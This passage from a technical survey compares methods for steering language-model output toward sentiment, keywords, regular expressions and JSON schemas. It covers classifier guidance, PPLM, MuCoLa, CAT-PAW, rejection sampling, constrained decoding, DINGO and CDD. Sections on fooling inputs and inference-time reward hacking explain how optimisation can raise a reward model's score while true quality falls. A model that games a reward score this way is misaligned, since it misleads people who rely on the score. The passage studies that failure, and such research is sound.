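AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen matching text above a randomly chosen non-matching one, so the full classifier ranked about four in five such pairs correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

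The classifiers were trained under favourable conditions. Kim and colleagues trained them only on the expressions used in the test, with 512 matching texts for each, all 64 tokens long like the test outputs. The non-matching texts either matched other expressions or were near misses, made by slightly altering matching texts. The training used about 240,000 text-expression pairs, with noise added as PLAID does.

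If the full classifier was tested on as many samples as Diffinity, its 2.27 per cent amounts to 50 texts out of 2,200, and none of its 700 JSON outputs was valid. Diffinity, using a calculated score, reached 92.9 and 68.4 per cent. Both used the same base model and guidance scale, so the difference must come from the score and its gradient.

A rise in the classifier's score from 0.4 to 0.6 also overstates the gain in the probability of a match. Half of the training pairs matched, but matches are much rarer when PLAID generates text without steering. Suppose one draft in 1,000 matches, and a classifier accepts 80 per cent of matching drafts and 25 per cent of the others. It would accept about 250 of the 1,000 drafts, and on average fewer than one of those would match. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of a match even if no gradient had been used to raise it.

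It is unclear how far this result generalises. The classifiers were small and only moderately accurate, and a better one might have guided PLAID more successfully. Diffusion-LM's learned classifiers did control parts of speech fairly well in short restaurant reviews. Kim and colleagues also tried only one guidance scale, 2.5, which they had found best for Diffinity.

The paper also doesn't report how often unguided PLAID satisfies the expressions, so it is unclear whether classifier guidance helped at all. Some patterns look easy to satisfy by accident. Ten of the 110 English patterns require only a word of a given length, and nearly every 64-token text contains a four-letter word. Always satisfying just three of the 110 patterns would score 2.7 per cent, more than any of the classifiers achieved. One possible explanation for the low scores is that the expressions also restrict the rest of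 the text. Some of those printed in the paper allow no digits or apostrophes, which would rule out a lot of ordinary writing. Another possible explanation is that the guidance damaged the text.

The result is weak evidence about softer attributes such as sentiment. One missing brace makes a JSON text invalid, so a draft can become much more like JSON without any gain in the satisfaction rate, whereas a somewhat more positive text counts as progress on sentiment. A higher sentiment score may still not reflect a real change in sentiment, and the evidence on that comes from comparing classifiers with one another and with human readers.

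### Disagreement between sentiment classifiers

The full results of the MuCoLa sentiment test by Kumar and colleagues show how much the results depend on each classifier's training data. The table gives the percentage of texts labelled positive, out of 300 texts of 20 tokens each.

| Steering classifier trained on | External, movie reviews | External, Yelp | External, 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
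| No steering | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| Movie reviews | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Yelp | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Both | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.0 |

On unsteered text, the movie-review and Yelp classifiers differ by one percentage point. After steering with the movie-review classifier, they differ by seven points, or about 21 texts. Some of the increase from steering was therefore specific to the movie-review data, but most was not, because even the Yelp classifier's figure rose by 30 points.

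The more accurate classifier did not steer better. The Yelp classifier had about 280,000 training examples per class and labelled 98 per cent of its own test set correctly, while the movie-review classifier had about 4,000 and labelled 92 per cent correctly. Yet steering with the movie-review classifier produced more texts that the external classifier trained on 15 datasets, which Kumar and colleagues consider the most reliable of the three, labelled positive. At 50 tokens, it labelled 91.3 per cent of texts positive with the movie-review classifier and 81.3 per cent with the Yelp classifier.

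Pynadath and Zhang (2025) compared four steering methods that used the same internal classifier, trained on Yelp reviews. The table shows the average probability of positive sentiment according to that classifier and two external ones.

| | Internal, Yelp | External, Yelp | External, movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 |
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 |
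| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 |

The internal classifier and the external Yelp classifier are both RoBERTa models trained on the same reviews, but the internal one uses GPT-2's embeddings. Different training data therefore can't explain why BOLT's score drops from 0.903 on the internal classifier to 0.747 on the external one. MuCoLa's score didn't drop, as it should have if the external classifier simply gave lower scores. BOLT seems to have produced wording that raised the internal classifier's score much more than the external one's.

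This affects the ranking of the methods. BOLT ranks above MuCoLa on the internal classifier, but below it on both external classifiers and with the human judges in the BOLT paper's own experiment.

Pushing harder on the internal score doesn't always widen the gap between internal and external scores. BOLT raises the logarithm of the positive probability, which flattens out as the classifier becomes certain, while DAB raises the positive logit minus the negative one. When the positive logit leads by 5, the classifier is 99.3 per cent certain, and the slope of the objective with respect to that lead is 0.007 for BOLT and 1 for DAB. DAB therefore keeps pushing strongly on a probability that is already near its limit. Even so, its drop on the external Yelp classifier was smaller than BOLT's (0.10 against 0.16), and it had the highest external scores of the four methods. On toxicity, too, the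 methods with the best internal results mostly had the best external results.

An external classifier can also be wrong. Dathathri and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positively, and an external classifier labelled 77.8 per cent of its passages positive, while human annotators labelled only 13.3 per cent positive. Part of this gap arises because only the annotators could answer "neither", but for full PPLM the two figures were just five points apart. The fine-tuned model was trained rather than steered, so the result shows only that an external classifier can miss a failure that is obvious to readers.

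### Fooling inputs

A fooling input gets a high score from a classifier although people see nothing in it that deserves the score. According to Dathathri and colleagues, unrestrained PPLM produces such inputs because it moves the text into regions where the language model assigns low probability. The classifier was trained on few or no examples from these regions, so its score is an extrapolation.

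Gradients are very good at finding these inputs because they can combine thousands of tiny changes. A 20-token draft in GPT-2 Large's embeddings consists of 25,600 numbers. If the score were a weighted sum of these numbers, a random step would raise it through some and lower it through others, and the effects would mostly cancel. A step along the gradient changes every number in the direction that raises the score, so it would have about 160 times (the square root of 25,600) the effect of a typical random step of the same length. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still be easy to fool with a small step along the gradient.

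This helps explain why most of MuCoLa's low-energy drafts were garbled without projection to the nearest tokens. Projection leaves only combinations of real tokens, but some of these also score highly despite being poor text. One of MuCoLa's samples for the prompt "The chicken" uses positive words but is ungrammatical: it praises the chicken as healthy and continues "the other two chicken is a very good".

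The same problem affects methods that give a scorer blends of tokens. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) introduces EntRGi, which steers discrete diffusion models with the gradient of a reward model. A blend gives a more accurate gradient, but a reward model trained on real tokens is less reliable on blends. At positions where the diffusion model is confident, one token dominates and the blend is close to a real embedding, so EntRGi uses the blend. Where the model is uncertain, EntRGi moves the input toward the embedding of an actual token. This makes the reward model's input more realistic, but the reward can still be wrong, and the paper lists reward hacking (raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure) as a remaining risk.

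False positives can also occur in fluent text made of real tokens. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses guided decoding to search for them. A model that tends to write bad answers proposes likely continuations, and the reward model's scores guide the choice among them. This finds answers that people would reject but the reward model scores highly. Optimising the reward alone can make answers incoherent, so the method includes a language-model term, much like the fluency term in an energy function. Here, that term helps produce mistakes that read well. Ordinary steering searches in the same way but starts from a better model, so it should find fewer of these mistakes.

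### When more optimisation makes the output worse

Recent work has studied this problem most closely for best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, while the reward model's score keeps going up.

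A toy example shows why. Suppose the reward model scores 99 per cent of answers correctly, and the quality of those answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1 per cent are worthless but get the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing a worthless answer | Average true quality of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.05 |

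Selecting from ten answers mostly yields good ones, but selecting from 300 almost always yields a worthless one. The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, searches for the selection strength at which true quality peaks. This requires a measure of true quality for at least a sample of answers.

How soon the decline begins depends on how common the errors are and how highly they score. In Lin and Zhang's experiments on Llama 3.1, selecting the best of 64 answers still improved safety, helpfulness and accuracy. The theory covers selection but not gradient methods. The decline could begin sooner with a gradient method, because it can construct texts that the base model would almost never produce, whereas selection is limited to what the model wrote. No experiment described here directly compares when the decline begins under the two methods.

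### Generative classifiers, pairs of classifiers and exact scores

One proposed remedy is a classifier that is harder to fool. An ordinary classifier can base its decision on a few telling words. A generative classifier asks how probable the whole text would be if a language model had set out to write something positive, and compares that with the probability for something negative:

$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{positive})}{p(x \mid \text{positive}) + p(x \mid \text{negative})}$$

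Every word affects both probabilities, and Kumar and colleagues hoped this would make the classifier more robust. For 12-token texts steered with movie-review data, the classifier reduced the gap between the movie-review and Yelp evaluations from 8.3 to 3.0 points. At 50 tokens, the gap was 8.7 points, slightly more than the ordinary classifier's 7.7.

One possible reason why the protection is limited is that the formula uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't penalise text that is very improbable under both. If a string of nonsense has a probability of 10<sup>−60</sup> as positive text and 10<sup>−62</sup> as negative text, the classifier gives it a 99 per cent probability of being positive.

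Kumar and colleagues also tried steering with a generative classifier that had not been trained on reviews. It put a description of the wanted or unwanted sentiment in front of the text and used GPT-2 to calculate the probabilities. At 20 tokens, the three external classifiers labelled 87, 91 and 93 per cent of the outputs steered with it positive. On the Yelp evaluation, it did better than any single trained classifier they used for steering. Because it was not fitted to a review dataset, it had no dataset-specific quirks for the steering to exploit, though GPT-2 has its own biases.

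Steering with two classifiers at once is a more direct remedy, since a text must then satisfy both. If each wrongly accepted 5 per cent of texts and their errors were independent, both would wrongly accept only 0.25 per cent. MuCoLa's scores from external classifiers rose when it used two. But both steering classifiers are RoBERTa models with the same embeddings, so their errors are probably related. Two of the three external classifiers also share training data with them, so the measured gain may be larger than the real one.

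Two classifiers also don't guarantee good text. At 12 tokens, a grammaticality classifier accepted only 55 per cent of the outputs, compared with 69 per cent for unsteered GPT-2. (The paper's figures for 50 tokens are unreliable, because the two-classifier row repeats the sentiment and perplexity values given for 12 tokens.)

For a formal specification, the best remedy is to replace the learned score with an exact one, as Diffinity does for regular expressions. MuCoLa's keyword threshold is similar, because a draft can meet it only by including the word. This remedy doesn't work for positive sentiment or politeness, because nobody has a formula for either.

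An exact score can also enforce a rule that only partly captures what the user wants. In Pynadath and Zhang's keyword test, only MuCoLa and COLD included a keyword every time. To check whether the keywords were used meaningfully, Pynadath and Zhang had GPT-4o write reference sentences on each topic and used BERTScore to measure how similar the outputs were in meaning. Despite always meeting the specification, MuCoLa and COLD scored lower (0.808 and 0.812) than BOLT and DAB (0.829 and 0.830), which means their texts were further from the intended topic. The differences are small but well outside the reported error margins.

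## Why does stronger steering not remove the remaining violations?

Stronger steering makes high-scoring texts more common, but it can't favour a text that meets the specification over one that breaks it and scores just as high. It also loses more of the base model's fluency for each gain in score. In left-to-right methods, the early words that determine whether a text can comply often don't affect its score when they are chosen. Some requests also combine requirements that few texts meet at once.

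### What perfect sampling would give

Suppose that 5 per cent of a base model's outputs comply with a specification, and that the attribute model scores these 0.9 and all the others 0.3. Suppose also that the sampler matches its target exactly, so that errors from searching and rounding play no part. If the sampler weights each text by its score, the share that complies is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.045}{0.330} = 13.6\%$$

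Weighting by the cube of the score raises the probability of compliance to 58.7 per cent. Each increase of 1 in the exponent triples the odds of compliance, because compliant outputs score 0.9 and violating outputs score 0.3. An exponent of 7 gives a probability above 99 per cent.

This works only because every complying text outscores every violating one. Classifiers have blind spots, as the previous section described, so suppose another 5 per cent of outputs violate the specification but also score 0.9. Any exponent now multiplies the complying texts and these false positives by the same factor, so they stay equally common and compliance can't pass 50 per cent. If the false positives score 0.95, slightly higher than the complying texts, too much strength reduces compliance.

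| Exponent | No false positives | False positives score 0.9 | False positives score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 49.99% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 50% | 16.5% |

In the last column, compliance peaks at about 42 per cent and then falls toward zero. The average score rises throughout, so only a check against the specification would reveal the decline.

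### Penalties and prohibitions

An exponent and a fixed penalty in an energy function are both soft constraints. A penalty of λ for breaking the specification multiplies a text's probability by e<sup>−λ</sup> before rescaling. This makes violations rarer but not impossible, whereas a hard constraint gives them a probability of zero.

How rare violations become depends on how often the base model already complies. A penalty of 10 multiplies the probability of every violating text by about 0.000045 relative to compliant texts. If 5 per cent of the base model's outputs comply, violations fall to about one output in 1,200. If only one in a million complies, the same penalty still leaves about 98 per cent of outputs in violation. A developer who chose the penalty by testing easy prompts, where the base model often complies, would not see this failure.

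A gradient method can't remove the remaining violations just by using an enormous penalty, because the penalty's gradient would outweigh the fluency term at every step. And where the score has levelled off, its slope is close to zero, so even a very large multiple of it may be too small to change a word.

MuCoLa's thresholds come closer to a hard constraint because the penalty on a violated requirement keeps growing, but the search has a time limit. In Kumar and colleagues' set-up, an ordinary run allows only about a dozen increases in the penalty. If every attempt fails, MuCoLa returns an unsteered sample, generated without any penalty.

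### What strength costs in fluency

In the first example, with an exponent of 1, the sampler is equally likely to produce a text that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.3 but is three times as probable under the base model. With an exponent of 3, the lower-scoring text must be 27 times as probable to be sampled equally often, and with an exponent of 10, about 59,000 times. For a 20-token text, a 59,000-fold drop in probability means a perplexity 1.7 times as high. Stronger steering therefore allows text that is increasingly improbable under the base model.

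Stronger steering does the most damage when a left-to-right method pushes toward an attribute at a position where it doesn't fit. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) blame the trade-off between control and fluency on such pushes. They steered PPLM toward military topics from the prefix "The potato". At a low strength, the text was about a popular vegetable. At three times that strength, the text described the potato as "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon collapsed into repeating "war". Just before "war" in that phrase, GPT-2's most likely next words were all about food and farming, such as "vegetables" and "crops", but PPLM's steering moved "war" to the top of the list.

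Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that sets the strength separately for each word. The simpler version adds up the probability that the base model gives to a list W of words related to the attribute, and compares the total with a threshold τ:

$$\lambda_i = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x_{<i})$$

Here λ is the overall strength and λ<sub>i</sub> the strength at position i. For PPLM's military topic, τ is 0.01. If λ is 0.09 and the listed words have a total probability of 0.002, the strength drops to 0.018. If their total probability is 0.03, the strength rises to 0.27. With the regulator, the potato text continued with "major crops" instead of "war weapons". The military words came a sentence later, when "army" and "navy" were already among GPT-2's candidates for the next word, and the text described the potato as food for the British navy.

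For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words, so the regulator strengthens the steering when the base model is about to write "awful" and steering can replace it with "delicious". A second version trains a small network to predict how relevant the next word will be to the attribute. This version mostly did slightly worse, perhaps because its automatically labelled training data were noisy.

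Gu and colleagues tested CAT-PAW on four steering methods, including three that don't use gradients during generation. They used each method to continue "My dog died" and "The food is awful" positively, at a range of strengths. They fitted a straight line to perplexity against the probability of positive sentiment, measured with an external classifier. The table gives the results for the word-list regulator.

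| | Slope, original | Slope, with regulator | Average perplexity, original | Average perplexity, with regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 | 56.8 | 40.7 | 28.3 |
| GeDi | 82.2 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 49.5 |
| DExperts | 64.5 | 29.8 | 56.8 | 56.1 |
| FUDGE | 72.5 | 17.7 | 64.3 | 62.9 |

Raising PPLM's positive probability by ten percentage points increased perplexity by about 14 points without the regulator and about 6 with it. The paper reports exactly the same regulated slope for PPLM on a second, easier set of prompts, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Distinct-n scores hardly changed, so repetition doesn't explain the lower perplexity. With each method at its best strength, the regulator raised human fluency ratings from 2.73 to 3.03 out of 5 for PPLM, but by no more than 0.05 for the other methods.

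The regulator improved control much less. Human judges also rated sentiment on a scale from −1 (the opposite of the request) to 1 (fully positive), with 0 meaning unrelated to the request. The regulator raised PPLM's average from 0.04 to 0.10, and the best result, for FUDGE with the regulator, was 0.23. Even that is closer to neutral than to positive, though these prompts are unusually hard to continue cheerfully.

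Some violations remain partly because the regulator is designed to protect fluency by weakening the steering wherever the attribute doesn't fit. If the listed words never become likely, steering stays weak throughout and the text can finish without the attribute. Words with several meanings can also trigger steering in the wrong context. "Tank", "company" and "win" are all on the military list, so a sentence about a business can switch the steering on.

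### When the trade-off is avoidable

Kumar and colleagues claim that MuCoLa doesn't trade fluency for control. In their toxicity test, a stricter threshold reduced variety slightly but didn't raise perplexity, and the share of texts that a classifier accepted as grammatical stayed at about 87 per cent. The thresholds helped preserve fluency, since a requirement stops affecting the text once the text meets it.

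The task also helped, because GPT-2 writes toxic text after a harmless prompt only a few per cent of the time, so avoiding it leaves plenty of fluent text to choose from. Requiring keywords leaves much less, since most natural sentences don't contain them. When Pynadath and Zhang reran MuCoLa on keywords, it succeeded every time but with a perplexity of 475, so the claim doesn't extend to every kind of requirement.

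The unavoidable part of the cost has an exact minimum. If P is the probability that the base model complies by itself, any distribution q whose texts all comply must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge -\log P$$

The minimum departure from the base model is 0.03 when 97 per cent of its outputs already comply, 3.0 when 5 per cent do, and 13.8 when one in a million does. A sampler reaches this minimum by producing only complying texts, in the same relative proportions as the base model. A larger departure does not necessarily make the text less fluent. For example, a model may rarely begin a sentence with "Zebras", but those sentences can be as fluent as any others.

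Any loss of fluency beyond what the constraint itself requires comes from the steering method. In Pynadath and Zhang's sentiment test, DAB beat MuCoLa on both control and perplexity, so producing positive text does not require perplexity as high as MuCoLa's. Du and colleagues' corrected samplers also beat MuCoLa on both measures.

Diffinity seems to be an even clearer exception, because its perplexity improved as the guidance scale rose, although its fluency ratings fell slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that weak guidance lets a draft drift from the pattern early, so it needs large, disruptive corrections later. The perplexity of unguided PLAID, 61.6, fits this explanation, since it was better than the perplexity under weak guidance and about the same as under strong guidance. However, only texts that matched the pattern were counted, so each scale's figure covers a different selection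 of texts.

### Judging an unfinished text

Suppose a sentence must end with "umbrella", and the text so far is "She looked at the sky and". The base model gives the next word "sighed" a probability of 0.8 and "grabbed" 0.2. Neither word is "umbrella", so a scorer that uses only the text so far scores them equally. Stronger steering raises the scores to a higher power, but they stay equal, so the method samples "sighed" 80 per cent of the time at any strength.

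A scorer that predicts the finished text could tell the two apart. If the sentence will end with "umbrella" 10 per cent of the time after "grabbed" but only 0.1 per cent of the time after "sighed", Bayes' rule gives "grabbed" a probability of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.001} = 96\%$$

Without that foresight, the requirement first affects word choice at the last word, after "sighed" has been generated. Strong steering can still force the word in, but the result is "She looked at the sky and sighed umbrella". A whole-sequence method could go back and change the verb. CAT-PAW's regulator would make this worse, because "umbrella" is very unlikely as the next word after "and", so steering would be weakest at the verb, where the choice matters most. Gu and colleagues list this lack of a global perspective as a limitation.

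FUDGE's classifier has this foresight, and for rhyme Yang and Klein also gave it the number of syllables left. On the Shakespeare couplets, FUDGE succeeded 44 per cent of the time, a model fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21 per cent of the time, and PPLM never succeeded in 154 attempts. PPLM's short horizon may not be the main cause of its failure, because its predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last hidden layer, which those predictors take as input, doesn't hold information about metre and rhyme in an accessible form.

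A model can meet some requirements without foresight. Yang and Klein call a requirement "prefix-checkable" if a system can guarantee that it meets the requirement by never choosing a word that immediately breaks it. A ban on the letter "e" is an example, provided the model always has another word available. Topic and formality aren't prefix-checkable, because a single word rarely determines either.

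Outputs may still violate a specification even when the decoder blocks every token after which no valid text is possible. Kim and colleagues tested such a decoder with GPT-2 Large. When a given word had to appear at a set position from the end, only 17.5 per cent of outputs complied, compared with 96.8 per cent for Diffinity. Blocking keeps the required word reachable but doesn't steer the model toward it, and GPT-2 mostly failed by adding other permitted text until it reached the token limit. The comparison somewhat favours Diffinity, which always writes exactly 64 tokens, so the position of the end is fixed in advance.

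### Requirements that conflict

Adding requirements lowers the success rate even when they don't conflict. If metre, rhyme and sentence ending were independent and equally hard, FUDGE's 44 per cent success rate at meeting all three requirements would mean about 76 per cent on each.

Texts that meet two requirements are much rarer when the requirements conflict. Suppose half of a model's texts are positive and 1 per cent contain "disaster", but only 5 per cent of the texts with "disaster" are positive. Then one text in 2,000 has both properties, compared with one in 200 if the properties were independent. If the score is again 0.9 for complying texts and 0.3 for the rest, cubing it raises compliance to only 1.3 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent in the first example.

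Kumar and colleagues tested such a conflict by asking MuCoLa for a positive continuation containing a word typical of negative text, or the reverse. They used two sentiment classifiers and one keyword, and MuCoLa failed about 90 per cent of the time. They explain that the two requirements are incompatible in most cases, but some of their successful samples clearly meet both. One uses the word "monster" in a positive sentence, recommending a book to "any monster or horror fan". Another, meant to be negative, calls a movie "a beautiful, wonderful, huge failure". Other published successes are nonsensical or ungrammatical.

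A request is impossible if no text can satisfy it, such as a three-token continuation that must contain five separate words. In a failed search, suitable texts exist but the method doesn't find one. A single example proves that a request is possible, as "The doctors saved all the victims" does for a positive text containing "victims". Even a thousand failed runs don't prove that a request is impossible, because a suitable text may still exist.

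Stronger steering often won't fix a failed search, because the requirements can cancel each other. If the keyword term pulls one position toward "disaster" with a slope of 2 and the sentiment term pushes it away with a slope of 2, the total is zero, and doubling both weights leaves it at zero. A writer would change the surrounding words instead, for example by turning "caused a disaster" into "narrowly avoided a disaster". In a draft with fixed positions, the extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so many tokens have to change together. Each of those changes might make the text worse by itself, and the conversion from vectors to tokens can also undo small steps.

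The scorers can also make a request impossible to satisfy, even if a writer could fulfil it. If the sentiment classifier rates every text containing "disaster" as negative, no draft can meet both thresholds. A different classifier or a looser threshold might help, but extra steps and restarts would not. The 90 per cent figure doesn't show how many failures were of this kind.

For some formal specifications, a program can check before generation whether any text could satisfy the request. For example, it can combine two regular expressions into one automaton that accepts only the texts matching both. The request is impossible if no path leads from the automaton's start state to an accepting state, and impossible within the output limit if the shortest such path needs more tokens than the limit allows. No comparable test exists for a request such as a positive review that must mention a disaster.

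## Which methods enforce a specification, and what do they cost?

Enforcing a specification requires a program that decides whether a text complies and a procedure that never returns a text the program rejects. The simplest procedure generates texts and discards those that fail. It works with any model but can take a very long time. Other methods block violations during generation. In tests they were usually faster, but some produced barely readable text, some reached the length limit before finishing, and some did not guarantee full compliance.

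### Generating and discarding

Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the model until one passes the check. If a share s of the model's texts comply, this takes 1/s attempts on average, or 100 at a compliance rate of 1 per cent. The number varies a lot. At that rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 texts will comply.

In return, rejection sampling keeps compliant texts in the same proportions as the base model, because it only discards failures. It therefore departs from the base model as little as full compliance allows, by the −log P of the previous section.

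An average compliance rate can make the number of attempts needed look much smaller than it is. Suppose outputs comply 75 per cent of the time for nine prompts in ten and 1 per cent of the time for the tenth. The average rate is 67.6 per cent, which suggests 1.5 attempts per compliant text, but the true average is 11 because the tenth prompt needs an average of 100.

Steering can reduce the number of attempts that rejection sampling needs, but it saves time only if it raises the compliance rate by a larger factor than it raises the time per attempt. PPLM's classifier version should take about 40 times as long as ordinary generation, so it would have to raise compliance from 1 per cent to 40 per cent to match rejection sampling without steering. Diffinity takes two to three times as long as its base model, so it would only have to double or triple compliance. The accepted texts then follow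 the steered distribution, not the base model's.

### Blocking tokens with an automaton

Constrained decoding converts the specification into a finite automaton, like the one Diffinity uses, and tracks the automaton's state as a left-to-right model generates text. Before the model draws each token, the decoder sets a token's probability to zero if no valid ending could follow it, then rescales the rest. For the expression `c(a|u)t`, the decoder allows only "a", "u", "at" and "ut" after "c". A program can compute the permitted tokens for every state in advance, so the check adds little time.

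Unlike rejection sampling, constrained decoding can change the relative probabilities of valid texts. Bayes' rule, applied at each token, multiplies the token's probability by the chance that the finished text will comply. Constrained decoding replaces that chance with 1 if a valid ending is possible and 0 if it isn't, so it treats a token that almost never leads to a valid text the same as one that nearly always does.

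Suppose a sentence must begin with either "It" or "The first rule of Fight Club is". The model starts with "The" 60 per cent of the time and "It" 40 per cent, but after "The" it writes the rest of the required opening only one time in a million. Rejection sampling would almost always return a sentence starting with "It". Constrained decoding would start with "The" 60 per cent of the time, and would then have to complete an opening that the model almost never writes.

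Kim and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small with constrained decoding on the same three choices of opening as Diffinity, each between "It" and an alternative. Under Llama 3.1, "The" is about ten times as likely as "It", "The first" is about a ninth as likely, and the full Fight Club opening is roughly 800,000 times less likely. GPT-2 produced these alternatives 110, 126 and 112 times out of 200, respectively, whereas Diffinity had shifted almost entirely to "It" by the second choice.

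GPT-2's own ratios will differ from Llama's, but they should still fall steeply as the opening gets longer, and GPT-2's choices hardly moved.

### Correcting the distortion

Some samplers enforce a grammar and also try to restore the model's relative probabilities for the outputs the grammar allows. Kim and colleagues mention grammar-aligned decoding (2024) and two 2025 methods, one using adaptive rejection sampling and the other MCMC.

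Adaptive rejection sampling uses failed attempts to rule out openings that can never lead to a valid text. Suppose 1 per cent of texts comply, and an early attempt rules out an opening that has a probability of 60 per cent. The success rate then rises to 2.5 per cent. The results stay exact because the excluded texts would all have failed anyway.

An MCMC method can instead use finished texts from constrained decoding as proposals and accept or reject each one with the Metropolis–Hastings test. In the Fight Club example, the test would accept about one in a million proposed switches from an "It" sentence to a Fight Club sentence, which cancels the decoder's bias.

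Both approaches need repeated attempts at the same task. According to Kim and colleagues, they help mainly when a user draws hundreds of samples for one specification. They therefore suit someone generating test data for a program, but not someone who needs a single JSON reply.

### Running out of tokens

Constrained decoding keeps a valid ending possible, but GPT-2 often reached the token limit before producing one. For example, if the second word must be "cat" and GPT-2 assigns "cat" a low probability after its first word, it can keep adding permitted letters to the first word until it runs out of tokens.

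Kim and colleagues compared GPT-2 Large using constrained decoding with the masked diffusion model LLaDA using an enforcement method called DINGO. The perplexity figures cover only texts that satisfied the pattern required of them.

| English pattern | GPT-2 Large: satisfied | Perplexity | LLaDA with DINGO: satisfied | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word at a given position from the start | 43.5% | 401.7 | 100% | 170.1 |
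| Word at a given position from the end | 17.5% | 70.3 | 100% | 219.2 |
| Two words, either order | 3.2% | 69.7 | 99.8% | 252.5 |
| Two words, fixed distance apart | 0.5% | 68.1 | 100% | 253.7 |
| Two words, given order | 3.5% | 71.2 | 95.5% | 234.5 |
| A word of a given length | 89.5% | 125.0 | 100% | 217.7 |

GPT-2 Large averaged 20.5 per cent, mostly because it never finished. It did well only on the last pattern, which ordinary text often satisfies by chance. On JSON, which has a more restrictive format, the three sizes of GPT-2 tested reached 75 to 79 per cent, and the smallest did best.

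A decoder could prevent this failure by also counting the remaining tokens and blocking any token that would leave too little room for the shortest valid ending. The text would then always comply, as long as some valid text fits within the token limit. But GPT-2 might still produce rambling text until the limit forces it to include the required words, so the fix would improve the satisfaction rate more than the quality of the writing.

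### DINGO: the most probable valid block

A masked diffusion model fills in positions in any order, so a left-to-right decoder can't simply block bad tokens as they arrive. *DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) solves this with dynamic programming. At each denoising step, the model gives every position its own token probabilities, and DINGO finds the valid combination of tokens whose probabilities have the highest product. It treats a position that is still masked as one that could become any token.

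Suppose two positions must read "New York" or "Los Angeles". The model gives "New" 0.6 and "Los" 0.4 at the first position, and "York" 0.1 and "Angeles" 0.9 at the second. Without a constraint, it writes "New Angeles". A greedy decoder that works from left to right picks "New" and must then pick "York", so the probabilities multiply to 0.06. DINGO picks "Los Angeles", for which they multiply to 0.36.

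It doesn't have to list every combination. For each position i and automaton state q, it stores only the most probable way of getting there:

$$W_i(q) = \max_{q'}\; W_{i-1}(q') \times V_i(q', q)$$

Here V<sub>i</sub>(q′, q) is the probability of the most likely token that moves the automaton from q′ to q. Diffinity's calculation has the same structure but adds the probabilities instead of taking the largest.

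Suresh and colleagues tested DINGO on requests for JSON that follows a given schema. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked model. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the schema.

| | No constraint | Greedy constraint | DINGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 57% | 80% | 100% |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 87% | 78% | 100% |
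| Dream, base | 15% | 23% | 100% |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85% | 30% | 100% |

Both instruction-tuned models performed worse with greedy blocking than with no constraint, partly because greedy blocking often produced only the beginning of a valid text. DINGO added less than 0.2 seconds per response, not counting the time to prepare the automaton.

Well-formed answers can still be wrong. When the instruction-tuned LLaDA solved mathematical word problems, DINGO raised the share of well-formed answers from 35 to 100 per cent, but only 32 per cent of the answers were correct, up from 19 per cent.

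DINGO's formal guarantee is also weaker than these results suggest. Suresh and colleagues prove that the output can always be extended to a valid text, provided that an extendable output of the right length exists, but not that the output is itself complete. They also prove that DINGO returns the single most probable valid block under independent token probabilities. This doesn't preserve the distribution, although they call the method distribution-preserving. In the earlier example, where "cat" and "cut" should appear 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of the time, DINGO would return "cut" every time. With several blocks, the output may not even be the most probable valid one.

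In Kim and colleagues' tests, enforcing the patterns greatly reduced text quality. LLaDA's perplexity rose from 23.9 without constraints to 222.8 with DINGO, and the fluency ratings for the six patterns were between 3 and 4 out of 100. One possible reason is that a pattern requiring "cat" somewhere doesn't restrict the text while plenty of placeholders remain, so the word may have to go into one of the last gaps whether it fits or not. The patterns also required randomly chosen words, whereas Suresh and colleagues' prompts described the desired output.

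LLaDA with DINGO complied with Kim and colleagues' JSON schemas only 63.3 per cent of the time. They allowed any text before and after the JSON, so almost any text could be the beginning of a valid output, and DINGO's guarantee rules out almost nothing. This can't fully explain the low compliance, because the same is largely true of the pattern with two words in either order, where compliance was 99.8 per cent.

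### Constrained Discrete Diffusion: projecting every step

DINGO handles only regular expressions. Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, describe a method, CDD, that accepts any requirement with a measurable violation, including a classifier's score. After a denoising step, it replaces the model's token probabilities x′ with the closest set of probabilities y that decodes to a permitted text:

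$$\min_{y}\; \mathrm{KL}(x' \,\|\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{arg\,max}(y) \in C$$

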